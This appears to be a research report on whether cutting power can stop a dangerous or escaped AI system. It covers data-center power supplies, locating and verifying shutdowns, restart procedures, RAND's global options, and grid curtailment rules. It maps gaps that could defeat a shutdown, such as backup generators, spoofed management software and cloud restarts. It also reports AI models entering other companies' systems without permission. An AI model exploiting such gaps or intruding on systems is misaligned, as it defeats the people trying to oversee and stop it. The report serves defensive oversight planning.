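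The Southaven plant, which a SpaceX subsidiary owns, also has many generators. State regulators counted 46 temporary turbines there in May 2026, 60 in June and 69 in July, according to Scientific American, which put the July capacity at about 1,775 megawatts. That averages 26 megawatts per turbine, so if the data center needed 1,000 megawatts, someone could shut down 30 turbines before it ran short. The better places to cut power are the gas supply that feeds all the turbines and the lines that carry their electricity into Tennessee.

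Opponents of the plant have tried to stop it through legal challenges. Mississippi allowed xAI to run the temporary turbines for up to a year without air permits because it considered them portable. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued under the Clean Air Act, and in May it asked for an injunction to halt them. The state had already issued a permit for a permanent plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of about 1,200 megawatts, and the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) appealed that permit. In July the state let 13 temporary turbines stay past their one-year limit, to the end of 2026, and set a timetable that allowed the last of the temporary turbines to remain until July 2027.

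xAI told the court that if power from Stanton Road stopped abruptly, its chatbot Grok "would largely cease to function", a passage quoted in Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026). This would be remarkable evidence for the power cut as a kill switch if the company had no reason to exaggerate, but it was arguing against an injunction. A Pentagon official who supported xAI made a narrower claim. ESG Dive quoted him as saying that without Colossus 2, xAI would lose capacity to train future versions of Grok. Scientific American likewise reported that Grok's training had moved there.

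On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Ten days earlier, she had rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the suit, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the plaintiffs. The suit is about pollution, and nobody in it claims that Grok is out of control, but it is a real attempt by outsiders to cut the power to a leading AI data center. More than five months after the plaintiffs asked for the injunction, no court had ordered a turbine to stop, and the fleet had grown by half in the first two of those months.

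### Gas, permits and maintenance

A utility can't cut off the power of a company that runs its own gas plant, but the company still depends on outsiders. A gas plant needs continuous outside supplies, and more of them than a battery or a solar panel does.

Gas is the most urgent of these needs. A data center can keep a day's diesel in tanks, but gas takes up so much room that most plants burn it as it arrives. A site could store liquefied gas or bring it in by truck, but the 100-megawatt plant above would need about one tanker an hour, and a gigawatt plant would need ten. Even an AI system that had taken over the turbines' controls could not stop someone from closing a hand-operated valve on the gas line several kilometers away.

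Closing a branch pipeline that serves only one power plant cuts off the plant's gas without taking any from homes or hospitals, whereas closing a main pipeline might affect them. The pipeline company probably already has the equipment, because American safety rules adopted in 2022 require operators of most large new gas transmission lines to be able to close valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. But the company has no reason to watch for a dangerous AI system, and its controllers have probably never planned for a call about one.

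Permits work much more slowly. They are most useful before a plant starts, when a state can refuse a permit without turning anything off. In 2026 New Mexico blocked the gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI and Oracle with a planned 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells. Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 opening as a result. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius was still struggling to get an air permit for a plant it needed for seven of its nine planned deliveries of computing capacity to Microsoft. These two cases are good evidence that permits can slow the growth of AI capacity, but Southaven shows that they do little once the turbines are running.

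Withholding maintenance is an even slower means of control. Gas engines that run continuously need fresh oil and spark plugs several times a year, and turbines need periodic inspections and replacement parts from a few manufacturers. If those companies withdrew their technicians, a plant with dozens or hundreds of small generators would lose them one at a time over months, so it would keep running through most emergencies.

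Self-generation can even add an independent company that is able to cut the power. The pipeline company Williams is building the gas plants at Meta's Ohio sites and will supply the power under contract. VoltaGrid, which rents out gas generators, plays a similar role for Oracle in Texas. In both cases the generators belong to a company that did not develop the AI, and its staff could stop them from inside the plant. Southaven lacks this check because the plant and the AI have the same owner.

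A gas plant is also hard to hide. Thomas identified many of the turbines at the 59 sites from air permits, which often list exact models, and checked construction on satellite images. Campaigners flew over Colossus 1 and found 35 turbines after xAI had applied for a permit for 15. A government could use the same methods to find where large AI systems are running, even at sites that no utility serves.

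### Data centers in orbit

Orbital data centers have almost none of these dependences. A satellite's solar panels can work almost without interruption in an orbit that follows the line between day and night, and the satellite needs no pipeline, fuel truck or maintenance crew.

So far the flights have been demonstrations. In May 2025 a Chinese company, ADA Space, and a research institute, Zhejiang Lab, launched 12 satellites that process data on board, the first of a planned network. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a small satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a data center processor, which ran a small language model. The chip draws at most 700 watts, about a third as much as an electric kettle.

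Companies have much larger plans for orbital data centers. Google said in 2025 that it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch as many as a million data center satellites. Supplying 100 megawatts in orbit would take about a quarter of a square kilometer of solar panels, if they converted 30 percent of the roughly 1,360 watts of sunlight that reach each square meter near Earth. The International Space Station's arrays, among the largest ever flown, produce roughly 200 kilowatts, one five-hundredth of that amount.

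If data centers are launched into orbit, outsiders could still isolate them by shutting down the ground stations that relay their data. American licensing rules have long required that satellites be able to reliably stop their radio transmissions. But a satellite that has stopped transmitting can keep computing, and laser links could connect it to others. Refusing to launch replacements would work only as the satellites wore out, probably over several years. A missile could destroy one satellite, but the debris would endanger everything else in nearby orbits, and this approach would not work against thousands of satellites.

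The best time to install a power switch is before launch, because adding one afterwards would be expensive. A builder could fit each satellite with a simple timer, separate from its main computers, that disconnects the solar panels and batteries from the AI chips unless a signal from the ground resets it. This would adapt the minute-by-minute message that Nitzberg suggested for chips on Earth.

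## Whether cutting power to one site stops the system

Cutting every source of power at a site, including batteries, stops the computers there. It stops the AI system only if the system runs nowhere else, the cut comes before it moves, and nothing restarts it afterwards. Much of this depends on how much power the system needs, because few places can supply hundreds of megawatts, while almost any office building can supply a few kilowatts.

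### The power needed for training and for one copy

A finished model is a large file containing its parameters, also called weights. To run the model at full speed, a computer has to load the whole file into the memory of its AI chips. Developers seldom publish the size of their leading models, but a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 500 gigabytes. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100 processors has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to run one copy, and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts.

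A building needs more power than its servers do. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, in which the research group explains how it sizes data centers, adds 14 percent for other computing equipment and then another 20 to 40 percent for cooling and electrical losses. With the higher allowance, one copy needs

10.2 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 16.3 kW,

about as much as eight electric kettles. One megawatt could therefore run 1,000/16.3 ≈ 61 copies.

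The number depends on the model and the hardware. A model with 2 trillion parameters would fill four of these servers, so only 15 copies would fit. Nvidia's newer GB200 rack holds 72 chips and draws about 120 kilowatts, so a megawatt supports five racks. Four of its chips can hold the 500-gigabyte model, so the five racks could run 90 copies. Each copy can also work on many tasks at once, because the chips process requests in batches. If every copy handled 30 tasks, a figure chosen for illustration, the original 61 copies could do the work of about 1,800 agents.

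Training takes thousands of times as much power as running one copy. The table applies Epoch AI's higher allowance to several cases. That allowance is about 2 kilowatts per chip at peak load, a third more than the rough figure behind the earlier estimate of 300 megawatts for xAI's Colossus 1, so the table gives a range for Colossus 1.

| What is running | Chips | Peak power | What an outsider might notice |
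|---|---|---|---|
| One copy on one server | 8 | 16 kW | Nothing |
| One GB200 rack | 72 | 190 kW | Nothing from outside; the landlord sees the power use |
| A small site sharing in a training run | 5,000 | 10 MW | A large utility account, perhaps a row of generators |
| Meta's 2024 Llama 3 training run | 16,384 | 33 MW | Cooling equipment, generators and a substation |
| Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 300–400 MW | All of these, plus gas turbines |

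A company that trained a model on 200,000 chips could then run 25,000 copies of it on the same chips, or eight chips per copy. Musk's claim that powerful AI needs a huge, visible building is therefore about right for training but wrong for running the trained model.

Cutting power to one site may eventually not be enough to stop a training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out one large training run. They expect developers to keep using a few very large sites because that is easier, unless it is forbidden. But a government secretly breaking an agreement to limit training would have a good reason to spread the work across smaller sites.

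### Finding a large site

A developer who wants 100 megawatts from the grid has to apply to the utility, usually years before the first server arrives, and say where the site will be, how much power it will draw and when. The utility then builds or enlarges a substation. A government looking for large AI sites can start with these applications, and the registration that FERC ordered in July 2026 would put many of these sites on one list.

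Outsiders without access to utility records can still find most of the very large AI data centers. Epoch AI starts from news reports, company announcements and permits, then searches satellite images for a substation, a line of backup generators, and cooling equipment, which looks like rows of boxes with fans around the building or on its roof. Together, these three features distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Epoch AI also uses air permits, as Thomas did for gas turbines, and sometimes uses thermal images from drones to see which equipment is in use.

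The cooling equipment also gives away roughly how much power a site uses, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, every fan 5.5 meters across, and its model put their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, 3 gallons a minute carry away 4.396 kilowatts of heat, which gives

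144,480/3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW.

Most sites can't be checked so neatly. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of computing power use are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Stargate Abilene, six methods gave estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. Estimates this accurate are easily good enough to decide which substation matters.

Satellite images can also show whether a building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia through 2026. In March, one building had its cooling towers, but no water vapor was rising from them and a crane still stood overhead, so the researchers judged that it wasn't yet operating at full capacity. By May, cars were parked outside and some of the fans had colored fringes in the images, a sign that they were spinning, because a satellite records different colors at slightly different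 moments. By August, a third building was running, and Epoch AI estimated the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Some of the rest may be missing because the group concentrates on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later. A government with its own satellites and the power to demand records could surely do better. But Epoch AI says that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts, that standard Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside, and that it often can't tell which company is using a known site.

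Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI computing, argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside a data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* agrees that chips can't be seen from orbit, but defends images as an independent check on company announcements, after finding that announcements about sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates didn't match what was on the ground. The case for images is stronger when the aim is to cut power, because someone who wants to disconnect a site needs its location and its power lines more than an inventory of its chips.

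### A few racks in a shared building

Many companies rent space in data centers shared with dozens of other tenants. In a building that draws 30 megawatts, a server running one copy of an AI system accounts for about 0.05 percent of the load. Its heat leaves through the same cooling towers as the other tenants' heat, and the utility meters the building as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists limits its method to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may sit in ordinary city buildings with no distinctive equipment outside.

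Landlords often meter each tenant's racks, so they know more than the utility does. A landlord can see that one rack draws about 10 kilowatts around the clock, but not what it is computing. A bank's fraud-detection model and an escaped agent could draw the same power on the same server. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to work out what chips are doing from their power use alone, at least when a government is using the chips and trying to disguise the work.

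Investigators would therefore have to trace the system through its network traffic, its cloud accounts and logs from companies that rent out computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives tracing an internet address as one example. The paper is by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. In its hopeful case, the system has reached only a few data centers that investigators can easily find. In its pessimistic case, many copies are running on home computers or a network of hijacked machines, and finding them all could be "effectively impossible", according to the paper.

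Even when the trace succeeds, cutting power to the building is a poor way to stop a system running on one server. Shutting off the 30-megawatt building would cut about 1,800 times the load of that server and its share of the cooling. The cloud provider or landlord can switch off the one server instead, so whoever can match a network address to a particular rack is better placed to stop the system than the utility is.

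Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the start, so that nobody has to search for secret data centers later. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so their supply chain is unusually easy to monitor. Inspectors could begin at once to count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to check that none leave. New chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach several known servers, but they would need better protection, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

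### Showing that the chips are unplugged

After a shutdown, somebody may have to prove that the chips are off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to power off any chips whose use the treaty's technical body couldn't verify well enough. On-site inspectors or another approved method would then keep checking that those chips stayed off. Chips that inspectors could verify would keep running, which gives countries a reason to join.

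A shutdown is easiest to verify when the whole site is off. The meter reading falls almost to zero, the cooling fans stop and the building looks cool in a thermal image. But a data center with its servers off still needs power for lights, security systems and some pumps. If these take 1 percent of the normal load of a 100-megawatt site, or 1 megawatt, an extra 100 kilowatts could easily go unnoticed, which is enough to run six copies of the example model. A grid meter also does not measure power from the site's own turbines and batteries, so inspectors would have to disconnect those separately or measure the current where it enters the data halls.

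If only some of the chips are supposed to be off, the building's total power use is weak evidence that they are. Its other servers may be busier one day than the next, and the difference could easily hide a running rack. Inspectors would have to unplug the chosen racks, seal the connectors and watch them with cameras. Two or three people with a cart can move a server, so the cameras have to cover the doors as well. None of this would detect chips that the owner never declared.

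Scher and Thiergart designed their methods to catch a powerful government that cheats. If an AI system has escaped its operator's control, the operator probably wants the shutdown to work, but the system might have access to the building's management software, which might report that a rack is off when it isn't. An inspector who clamps a handheld meter around the rack's power cable doesn't depend on that software. Such "low-tech" methods are safer here, and they are the ones that already exist.

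The draft treaty also allows inspectors to restrict the connections between chips instead of switching the chips off. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text but not the large volume of data that chips exchange during training. This limit would let a country keep running its chatbots while it stopped training new models. It wouldn't stop an escaped system, because the system could keep running without further training.

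### Whether the cut comes in time

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can intervene without fully understanding what is happening. This matters because deciding to act can take longer than disconnecting the machines.

The Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026 shows how long detection can take. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models went "unchecked" on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four public services. Lieu is a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, so the article is advocacy, but the delay is still striking. When Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, it found three cases since April in which its models had entered other companies' systems without permission. A switch could not have helped in those cases because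 the company discovered them only afterwards.

The article doesn't mention any of the models copying themselves. If they were running on OpenAI's servers the whole time, the company could have ended the intrusion on any of the four days by stopping those servers, but no alarm led anyone to act.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Axios reports that an automated monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and that staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. However, the company already understood that incident when it made the calculation, and the next one may look different.

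Thirty minutes is fast for an organization but not for a computer network. Sending the 500-gigabyte model through a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes

500 × 8/10 = 400 seconds,

or about seven minutes. At 1 gigabit per second it takes 67 minutes, and at 100 megabits per second about 11 hours. An operator can therefore gain time by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that store the weights, and can gain much more by stopping the weights from leaving at all. Scher and Thiergart call such security a promising basis for monitoring every copy of a model, because it keeps all the copies in places that inspectors can watch.

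In tests, AI agents have carried out many of the steps needed to copy themselves to other machines, but it is uncertain whether a copy could keep running for long while people tried to remove it.

A slow shutdown method can use up all the time gained by quick detection. If OpenAI's staff stop a server themselves, or an engineer opens the breaker between the backup batteries and the servers, the machines go off within seconds. If the utility cuts the grid supply instead, a site with full diesel tanks might run for another day and a half. A grid cut might still be useful against a training run that will take months, but it is far too slow for a system that could leave the site in an hour, and the switch to generators would warn the system that something was happening.

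### Restarting after a cut

A finished model in storage survives a power cut, as a training checkpoint does. Hard disks keep their data for years without electricity, and flash drives usually for months at least. Companies also keep backups in other cities so that a fire or flood can't destroy a model that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. When the power returns, an operator can load the file and run the same model again.

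When one site loses power, ordinary cloud software may restart the system elsewhere before any person does, even if the system has no plan or desire to survive. Cloud companies use a control program to keep a chosen number of copies of each service running. If a machine stops responding, the program starts a replacement on another machine, often within minutes and sometimes in another building.

Somebody therefore has to cancel the job in the control program before or while cutting the power. If the system may have taken over that program, responders first need to disconnect the remaining sites from the network so that no replacement can start there.

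Before the power comes back, engineers should leave the network cables unplugged, since a server that restarts with its old connections can resume its old work. They should copy the disks for investigators, then remove the model and any scheduled tasks that would launch it. They should also cancel the passwords and digital keys the model used, including those for accounts at other companies. Most servers contain a small management computer that runs on standby power even when the server appears to be off, so engineers should check or replace its software too. Restarting the machines is reasonably safe only after these steps, and it should be done a few machines at a time from a clean copy of the operating software.

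Cutting power to one site may not end the effects of an AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. If an agent has already sent payments, changed a company's code or left ordinary programs running on other people's computers, those effects continue after its own server loses power. An investigator has to find and reverse each one.

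### Options against a system that has spread

Cutting power to one site achieves little once copies of the system are running in many countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do in that situation. He assumed that the system posed an imminent and catastrophic threat and had already spread around the world, or soon would. He considered only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice, which excluded local power cuts. He also excluded physical attacks on power plants because he doubted that anyone could carry out enough of them.

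The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding in space produces a burst of energy that can induce damaging voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would expose roughly 100,000 square kilometers to a strong pulse, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

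An electromagnetic pulse attack would make sense only if the pulse destroyed the right electronics, and nobody can know whether it would without trying it. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding, much like a data center, reduces it about tenfold. The United States would also need enough suitable weapons, and the attack would have to hurt the AI system more than it hurt the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate against what would look exactly like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all of these conditions would hold.

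The pulse might do its greatest damage to the electricity grid. The effect would then be a continent-wide power cut, and data centers with working generators would keep running after most nearby homes had lost power.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical harm. Vermeer looked at three ways to do it.

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that tell data where to go. The government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.
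- **Names.** Twelve organizations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, run the root servers of the system that translates web addresses into numbers. Shutting these down would stop most lookups after about a day. But a program that already knows the numbers doesn't need the lookups.
- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would carry some of the rest.

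He judged the second perhaps the most practical and a complete physical shutdown impossible in the time available. All three would only contain the system. People would still have to find and remove every copy, coordinating the work without the internet. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks, emergency services and factories would lose connections they rely on.

Vermeer's third option is to fight the system with other AI. One kind of program, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them. Its operators could give it entire data centers, while the rogue system would probably have only the machines it could break into. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them. A tightly controlled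 hunter might lose to an opponent without such limits, but giving it enough freedom to win might let it escape control too.

None of the options looked reliable to him. He concluded that prevention matters most, and that governments should plan together before a crisis so that they could take many coordinated local and national actions instead of one desperate global one. He calls the study preliminary, and it concerns the worst case he could define.

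### While the system still depends on a few machines

Vermeer is less pessimistic about a system that people can still locate. If specific targets are known, he writes, other responses would probably be better than a pulse, such as cutting power to a group of data centers or a region. The MIRI researchers largely agree. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutting down a system confined to data centers as relatively straightforward technically. For one that has spread to personal computers, it proposes only further research into measures such as shutting down parts of the grid.

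An escaped system would probably begin in the easier situation. Each copy of the example model needs eight data-center processors or the equivalent. Few homes or small offices have such hardware, and the companies that rent it out keep records of their customers. A smaller version might fit on a gaming computer but would probably be less capable.

This advantage disappears quickly as the number of locations grows. Suppose investigators have a 95 percent chance of finding and stopping each copy in time, and each copy is in a separate building. If the chances are independent, they stop all of 10 copies 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰) and all of 61 copies only 4 percent of the time. The real chances wouldn't be independent, since one good clue might expose many copies or a shared blind spot might hide them all. Still, because the chance of stopping every copy falls as the system spreads, an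 hour at the beginning can be worth more than a week later on.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two of the same MIRI researchers, calls on governments to prepare for this before an emergency. It proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI worldwide for years, not a device that cuts power. The switch could have several levels, from stopping one system to stopping all advanced development, and a first version might cover only the United States. The paper leaves open how far AI could spread before the switch became unworkable. It also acknowledges that a system or political faction that gained control of the switch could use it against everyone else.

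Their case rests on the belief that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe. Many people reject that belief, but the preparations are useful to them too, because the same measures help against criminals and accidents. The earlier MIRI paper rates how ready each measure is. It finds no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centers, but it finds that location tracking built into chips and the monitoring of consumer computers still lack working prototypes or a settled design. Governments could therefore start on the measures that would help while a system is confined to data centers, but they can do little to prepare for one that also runs elsewhere.

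## Contracts and grid rules that already allow power to be cut

Utilities and grid operators can already reduce or cut off electricity to many large customers under ordinary contracts and grid rules. The Texas grid operator can order certain data centers off the grid within 30 minutes, and Québec's public utility can give cryptocurrency miners two hours' notice to reduce their use to 5 percent of its recent peak. Officials wrote these rules to protect the grid during shortages, not to control AI. Most of the rules limit only what a site takes from the grid, so its owner can often comply by running the computers on generators instead.

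### Five kinds of energy contract

A data center's owner usually signs several electricity contracts. Ending one may cut off the building's power, while ending another changes only who pays whom.

| Contract | What it covers | What happens if it ends or the customer breaks it | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power purchase agreement | The price of a power plant's output, often for 10 to 20 years | Payments stop, but the grid normally keeps delivering | No effect on delivery |
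| Utility service agreement | Delivery and billing at the customer's meter | The utility can disconnect the site | Days or weeks after written notice; at once for an electrical hazard |
| Interconnection agreement | The physical connection, its equipment and its maximum load | The utility can disconnect the site if the customer doesn't fix the problem | Often a month or more; at once in a grid emergency |
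| Interruptible tariff | A lower price or faster connection for a customer that accepts cuts | The customer pays a penalty or, if the utility controls a switch, loses power | Seconds to hours |
| Demand-response contract | Payment for using less power on request | The customer loses the payment or owes a penalty | Minutes to a day, and the customer does the reducing |

Suppose a company with a 100-megawatt data center in Virginia signs a power purchase agreement with a solar farm in Texas at $40 per megawatt-hour. The farm sells its electricity on the Texas market. When the market price is $30, the company pays the farm the $10 difference, and when the price is $55, the farm pays the company $15. If the farm cancels the agreement, these payments stop, but the data center keeps running because its electricity comes from the Virginia utility.

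The seller in a power purchase agreement can cut off a data center's power if its plant stands next door and supplies the site directly. If Williams, the pipeline company building gas plants for Meta in Ohio, stopped its generators in a contract dispute, the data center would have to find another source or shut down.

A utility can disconnect a customer that doesn't pay, but American rules generally require written notice and a waiting period, often about ten days, and the customer can take the dispute to the state's utility commission. A utility can disconnect a customer immediately if the wiring is dangerous, but these rules address the danger of fire or electrocution, and a utility would be stretching them if it cut off a customer because of its software.

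Interconnection agreements for data centers vary by utility, but FERC's standard agreement for large power plants gives an idea of how quickly a connection can be cut. A party that breaks the agreement has 30 days to fix the breach, or up to 90 if the fix takes longer. In a grid emergency, the agreement allows immediate disconnection.

The fastest contracted cuts are automatic. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, pays some industrial customers to install relays that disconnect them within half a second if the grid's frequency falls to 59.7 hertz. But under most demand-response contracts, the customer's own staff or software reduces the load, and the utility checks the meter afterwards.

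### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has gone further than most places in setting rules for cutting power to data centers. Its Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, mainly covers new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more. The Public Utility Commission of Texas writes the detailed rules.

The law's broadest power applies during load shedding, when a grid operator disconnects customers to keep the grid from collapsing. At the worst point of a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to shed about 20,000 megawatts, and whole neighborhoods lost power. The Texas Utilities Code, in *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2025), now requires a procedure for curtailing large customers on high-voltage lines. The utility must install any equipment needed for curtailment before it connects the customer. The requirement covers only customers connected after December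 31, 2025, so data centers connected by then are exempt. The trade publication Utility Dive notes that it is aimed at non-critical customers.

ERCOT can also turn to sites with their own generators before it sheds load. Large customers must tell their utility about their backup generation, and the utility passes the information to ERCOT, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas summary of the law. A House committee's version of the bill, the Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6* (2025), defined backup generation as generation that could serve at least half of a site's demand. After using nearly all the reserves on the market, ERCOT could have such a site either run its generators or curtail its load. The commission's draft rule of March 2026 kept that choice, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. If a 100-megawatt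 site with 100 megawatts of diesel generators chose to run them, it would free all 100 megawatts for the grid without shutting down any chips.

Stricter terms apply to a data center that shares a grid connection with an existing power plant. On July 24, 2026, the commission approved a 260-megawatt AI data center planned with Google beside the Goodnight wind farm in Armstrong County. *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, sets out the conditions. During a transmission emergency, the data center must disconnect fully from the grid within 30 minutes of ERCOT's instruction, without compensation. ERCOT must give at least 60 minutes' warning "when practicable". The conditions bind any later owner, and the commission will review them after three to five years.

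The wind farm can produce 265.5 megawatts, and an earlier order already required a neighboring data center to give up that amount in an emergency. The developers argued that disconnecting the second data center as well would count the same wind farm twice. The commission disagreed, because if the second data center stayed on, it would use the wind power before it reached the grid. Even with the farm at full output, the data center's 260-megawatt demand would leave only 5.5 megawatts for everyone else. The two data centers must therefore be ready to give up a combined 525.5 megawatts.

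Crusoe, the original developer, also objected that shutting down within 30 minutes would break hardware and could lose data. The commission treated this as a business risk that the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. The objection about data is weak for AI training, since half an hour is ample time to save a checkpoint. Hardware damage is a more plausible concern, but the commission decided that it did not justify exempting an AI data center.

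The Goodnight order is probably the closest thing in force to a power switch for a large AI site, but it covers only the grid connection. The wider site will also have 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines. If the owners ran a cable from those turbines to the data center, the data center might be able to keep computing while complying with ERCOT's instructions. White & Case suggest that the 30-minute rule could encourage developers to install long-lasting batteries or build sites with no grid connection.

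### Cryptocurrency miners in Québec and Kazakhstan

Cryptocurrency mines, like AI data centers, are buildings full of chips that run day and night. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate tariff for mines of 50 kilowatts or more, Rate CB, whose full text is in *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026). The tariff offers only non-firm service, meaning the utility doesn't promise uninterrupted delivery. On two hours' notice, the utility may limit a mine to 5 percent of its highest demand in the past 12 months, for up to 300 hours a year. The article on curtailment doesn't require a shortage, so Hydro-Québec seems to have more discretion to cut power than ERCOT does.

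Such a limit would stop a large training run but leave enough power to run a finished model. A 100-megawatt site could still draw 5 megawatts, enough for about 300 copies of the 500-gigabyte example model. The utility would use up its 300 hours in twelve and a half days if it cut power continuously.

The limit is enforceable through price. A mine that ignores it pays $1 for every kilowatt-hour above the limit. If the utility can't reach anyone, the tariff treats the customer as having refused, and the mine pays the same penalty. A dollar is enough to deter miners, who usually earn something like 10 cents from a kilowatt-hour, but it might not deter an AI company. The low end of Thomas's estimate, $10 million a year for each megawatt, comes to

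$10,000,000 / 8,760 MWh ≈ $1,140 per MWh,

or $1.14 per kilowatt-hour. That is in American dollars, while the penalty is in Canadian ones, so a company under the same tariff could pay it and still come out ahead.

In June 2026, Hydro-Québec also proposed higher ordinary prices for cryptocurrency miners. A large mine that runs constantly pays about 6.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, including the charge for its peak demand, and would eventually pay about 19.8 cents. The increase could close mines without anyone cutting their power, but an AI company could easily afford it.

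Québec also decides which miners get power. According to Hydro-Québec, the provincial government must authorize any blockchain project of 50 kilowatts or more before it can join the tariff. Hydro-Québec's *Québec's blockchain industry* reports that in November 2022 the utility asked its regulator to suspend the allocation of power still set aside for miners, and that the regulator ruled on a provisional suspension ten weeks later. A process that takes ten weeks can keep new mines from opening, but it is much too slow for an emergency.

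Many cryptocurrency miners moved to Kazakhstan after China banned mining in 2021, and the country ran short of electricity that winter. The national grid company, KEGOC, physically disconnected registered mines from January 24, 2022, until the end of the month. It could do this easily, but unregistered mines may have accounted for most of the demand. A few months earlier, the energy ministry had estimated that they were using up to 1,200 megawatts, about twice as much as registered ones. Investigators had to track them down, and in March the authorities reported closing more than 100.

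### Google's agreements and PJM's non-firm service

Google has agreed with several American utilities to cut its data centers' power use by up to 1 gigawatt in total at critical times. Two of the agreements, announced in August 2025 with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, specifically cover machine learning. When a utility asks for a reduction, Google's software postpones work that can wait, such as processing videos, or moves it to another region.

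Unlike a switch to diesel, this reduces the computing at the site. It is also good evidence that an operator can separate urgent work from work that can wait. But some of the computing may continue in another city, and the reduction depends on Google's scheduling software. An AI system that had taken over that software could ignore the request.

PJM tried to make curtailment a condition of service for large customers that had not matched their demand with new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

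PJM filed another plan on November 16. Under it, PJM would study requests from power plants and large customers together, finish the studies in one year instead of two, and create new transmission services for data centers (PJM, 2026). Other grid operators filed plans at about the same time, some focused on flexible loads (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). With non-firm service, a customer usually connects sooner in exchange for letting the grid operator interrupt its service when power is short.

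### Leaving the grid without stopping

Grid operators can clearly order hundreds of megawatts of computing off the grid, sometimes within half an hour. This is much weaker evidence that they can stop the computing, because a site with backup power can keep running. On July 22, 2026, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts, according to PJM's November figure, left the grid by accident and apparently kept computing. If PJM had ordered the same sites to curtail that morning, they could have complied fully without switching off a server. At a site like Microsoft's in Atlanta, whose AI processors have no backup power, the same order would have stopped them.

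The rules also specify when an operator may cut power. ERCOT can cut power to the Goodnight data center only in a transmission emergency, and an AI model escaping while the grid is operating normally would not qualify. A grid operator that invented a shortage to justify a cut would be misusing its powers, however good its reasons.

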